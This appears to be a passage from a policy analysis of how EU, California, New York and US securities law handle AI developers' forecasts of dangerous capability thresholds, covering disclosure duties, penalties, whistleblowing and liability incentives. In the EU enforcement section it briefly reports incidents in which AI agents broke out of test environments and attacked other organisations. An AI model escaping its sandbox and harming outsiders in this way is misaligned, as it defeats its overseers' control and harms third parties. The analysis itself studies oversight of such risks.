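The main weakness is that the Code sets no limit on the width of the forecast range. "Between six months and five years" might comply, although it would be almost impossible to prove wrong. Still, signatories must keep the estimate up to date, reassess their frameworks at least once a year and explain every change. Within a few years, the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, should have a dated series of forecasts from each signatory to compare with what happened.

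The Code also includes a form of retrospective review. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin that accounts for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", weak elicitation, and improvements made after the assessment. A developer that underestimated its last three models should therefore apply a larger margin to the next one, though the Code doesn't specify how much larger.

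### What the AI Office and evaluators receive

Before releasing a model, signatories send the AI Office a Model Report. In it they justify their conclusion that the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. They also describe how they plan to develop the model over the next six months and how later models may differ. For their most capable models, they normally update the report at least every six months. They can redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it, so the AI Office should see much more than readers of a public system card.

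Signatories must include all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test. If a fault such as an unnoticed refusal affected 10% of a model's attempts, five random samples would have only a 41% chance of including at least one case (1 − 0.9^5), compared with over 99% for 50 samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it should for any test used to support a claim that a model is below a threshold.

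Independent evaluators must normally test the model as well. They must not depend on the developer financially, and Samwald and colleagues suggest that 20 business days or more is enough for most tests. A developer can skip this step if the model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty. The duty only covers testing the model, so it doesn't entitle evaluators to see the developer's forecast or the reasoning behind its verdict, which only the AI Office is sure to receive.

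The public gets only summaries, and only where they are necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Developers can remove sensitive commercial information from them. METR (2025) made the forecasting duty easier to follow by releasing a template framework, open to anyone, with a section on estimated timelines. If developers published that section, outsiders could score their estimates too.

### Enforcement in Europe so far

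Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents and get access to models for evaluation, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also require corrective measures. The maximum fine is 3% of yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it also applies to misleading answers to a formal request. A developer that signs and follows the Code still doesn't have conclusive proof that it complies with the Act.

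Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of the riskiest class of models got additional questions about their safety duties. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September and the number of recipients as more than 30.

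The first test of these powers concerns the incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations. The Commission asked both companies for more information in October. By 6 December it was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

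The AI Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers incidents during testing. This dispute also matters for threshold forecasts because, if the exemption is broad, the AI Office may struggle to enforce duties about a model that a developer uses only to build its successor. Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends heavily on such models.

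Staffing may be a further problem. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models. But 36 may be enough to check thresholds at a few leading developers. METR's assessment of Anthropic's acceleration took about 28 person-weeks, so 36 people with no other work could complete roughly 60 such assessments a year. Finding people with METR's expertise is probably harder than finding enough people.

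### California: liability without a duty to forecast

California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds, and then comply with it. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. Outsiders therefore get a dated explanation whenever a developer rewrites a threshold, but the developer doesn't have to say whether its model crosses the threshold as previously worded.

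With each new model, these developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved, though they may lawfully involve none. They can redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what kind of information they removed and why. They must keep the unredacted version for five years, so the state could later compare what a developer published with what it knew.

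Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that certain kinds of incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The larger developers also may not mislead people about whether they comply with their own frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. As in an audit, a forecast isn't a violation just because it turns out wrong, but an honest forecast that ignored obvious evidence could be, because it would not be reasonable.

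A case over Anthropic's August statement that acceleration was "less than a factor of 2" could be difficult. The state would first have to connect AI research to one of the catastrophes the law covers, such as a model escaping its developer's control, or treat the statement as a claim about compliance with the framework. It would then have to show that leaving out the company's uncertainty was materially misleading. Anthropic would have a strong defence, because the statement matched its central estimate.

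Only the Attorney General can sue for these violations, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company with $40 billion in yearly sales takes in that much in about 13 minutes, whereas the EU's maximum fine of 3% of sales would cost it $1.2 billion. Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith exception and removed contractors from whistleblower protection. Lawmakers also made risk assessments of internally used models confidential, so developers now send summaries of them to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

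The whistleblower rules cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe there is a substantial danger or a violation. The list of protected recipients doesn't include outside evaluators, which is a serious gap for anyone who checks developers through staff interviews. A safety researcher who reported a misleading threshold verdict to the Attorney General would be protected, but one who gave METR the same information would have to rely on other laws or on a contract.

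### New York from January 2027

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version is closer to California's law than the original was, but it creates an office within the state's financial regulator that can write further rules.

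*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* contains the same ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk and the same duty to disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) also requires developers to register, and they can face a penalty of $1,000 a day if they fail to file or to correct false information in the filing.

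On 17 November, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The new office could eventually matter more than the unit, because the office's rules might specify what a useful summary of a threshold assessment contains. Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency and safety frameworks for the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

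### When a threshold statement appears in a prospectus

A company that offers shares to the public in the United States files a registration statement, which includes the prospectus. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic's November wording therefore matters under section 11 only if it remains in the version that takes effect.

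A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For uncertain events, courts consider both the probability of the event and the size of its effect. A 10% chance that crossing a threshold will stop a company's main product for a year could easily be material, while a minor new safeguard might not be, even if it is almost certain.

Forecasts get less protection in an initial public offering than later. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 shields many forward-looking statements by listed companies if the company adds meaningful warnings, or if the claimant can't prove that the company knew the statement was false. The Act excludes initial public offerings, though a company can still argue that specific warnings made it unreasonable to rely on a forecast. An older SEC rule protects some forecasts made in good faith and on a reasonable basis,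 but it mainly covers financial projections and management's plans, and may not cover a forecast of what an AI model will be able to do.

A statement that a threshold "has been met" because of expected progress is largely an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion doesn't become an untrue statement just because it proves wrong. It can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion. For example, a developer might write that it believes its next model will stay below a threshold, but omit that it has run no relevant tests or that its own forecasting team put the chance of a crossing at 70%. But the company doesn't have to disclose every piece of contrary evidence.

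A warning can also mislead if it describes a risk as something that might happen when it already has, and some courts have allowed claims against companies on that basis. Anthropic avoids this problem in its amended filing by admitting that it had previously been late to recognise an acceleration.

Company directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they reasonably investigated the statements, so they have a reason to ask for the private evidence behind a threshold statement. Their check would be confidential and probably less expert than METR's, but a company that needs their help to sell its shares can't easily refuse it.

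Section 11, however, protects investors, whose interests differ from the public's, so it works best against threshold errors that lower the share price. Suppose someone buys shares at the offering price of $100 and they fall to $70 after the company discloses that its model has crossed a threshold. The buyer's claim starts at $30 a share, but drops to $5 if the company proves that $25 of the fall had other causes. If the shares instead rise to $130 because the model is more capable than the company had said, the buyer has no loss to recover, even if the public faced a greater danger than the prospectus indicated.

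### Proposals for federal law and for New York

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. According to Mills, the bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A 90-day violation could cost a developer $22.5 million, which would give it a reason to correct a misleading verdict quickly. Under California's law, the maximum penalty for a violation does not depend on how long it lasts.

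In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for a federal law, though not a bill, that include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators placed inside companies. Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive, has already let in such evaluators voluntarily. He writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. A law would be more reliable than the voluntary arrangements only if it stopped companies from ending the evaluators' access or removing their main findings.

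He also proposes speed limits on AI development to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human researchers. Such limits would need an agreed measure of the pace of progress. If the law relied on each developer's own acceleration factor, a developer close to the limit would have a much stronger reason to underreport it, for example as 1.9 instead of 2.1. Outside auditors would need access to the underlying data from the start.

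A proposed second RAISE Act in New York would require independent audits licensed by the state and might limit developers' computing power, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Separately, a New York State Senate bill would have the state update its rules for outside verifiers as gaps in their work appear.

More audits wouldn't necessarily give the public better information about how far AI is automating AI research. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Builds AI* that the transparency laws then in place did not focus on measures of this automation. Experts from companies, government and universities at their workshop disagreed about how to interpret such evidence. A law could require developers to report these measures without requiring everyone to interpret them the same way.

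### Whether liability makes forecasts better

Liability may make a developer check its statements more carefully, but the developer can also avoid liability by saying less. In a comment on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a reader of the forum LessWrong argued that the law's ban on misleading statements encourages companies to avoid discussing catastrophic risk. This objection is stronger for forecasts than for test results, because California requires developers to summarise their assessments but not to make forecasts.

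Studies disagree on whether the threat of lawsuits makes companies publish fewer profit forecasts. In 2009, Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk studied 827 lawsuits over disclosure and found that companies tended to provide less information after being sued. An earlier study by Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson found that technology companies issued more forecasts after the 1995 law protected them. But in 2019, Joel Houston and colleagues found that companies issued fewer forecasts when legal changes made lawsuits less likely, and more when lawsuits became more likely. One explanation is that companies sometimes disclose bad news early to avoid being sued for hiding it. Investors also press companies for profit forecasts, while AI developers face no similar pressure to forecast dangerous capability thresholds.

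Anthropic's filing shows both effects. Its admission about late detection is more candid than its original warning. Legal risk may have encouraged this candor, although METR's work and the regulator's review of the filing could also have contributed. But the company gave few details of the progress it expected, and Zinner notes that some of the forecasts behind its determination are still not public.

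Publishing a numerical probability should carry less legal risk for an honest developer than its lawyers might fear. If the developer publishes a 30% chance of crossing a capability threshold by June and the crossing happens, that doesn't make the forecast false. A claimant would need evidence that the developer didn't believe the figure or had no reasonable basis for it. "We do not expect a crossing" sounds more cautious but is easier to attack, because it omits the substantial chance the developer saw. The greater danger is that staff stop writing down their private estimates because a court could demand them. Reviewers would then lose the records they need to judge whether a forecast was reasonable at the time.

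Liability therefore seems likely to help only when the law also requires a forecast and a record of how the developer made it. EU law has most of these elements but keeps the forecasts private. California could require developers to publish a probability for each threshold once a year, and presume good faith when the figure matches the developer's dated internal estimate. A developer that published 10% when its internal estimate was 50% would lose the presumption of good faith, and one that published nothing would violate the duty to publish.
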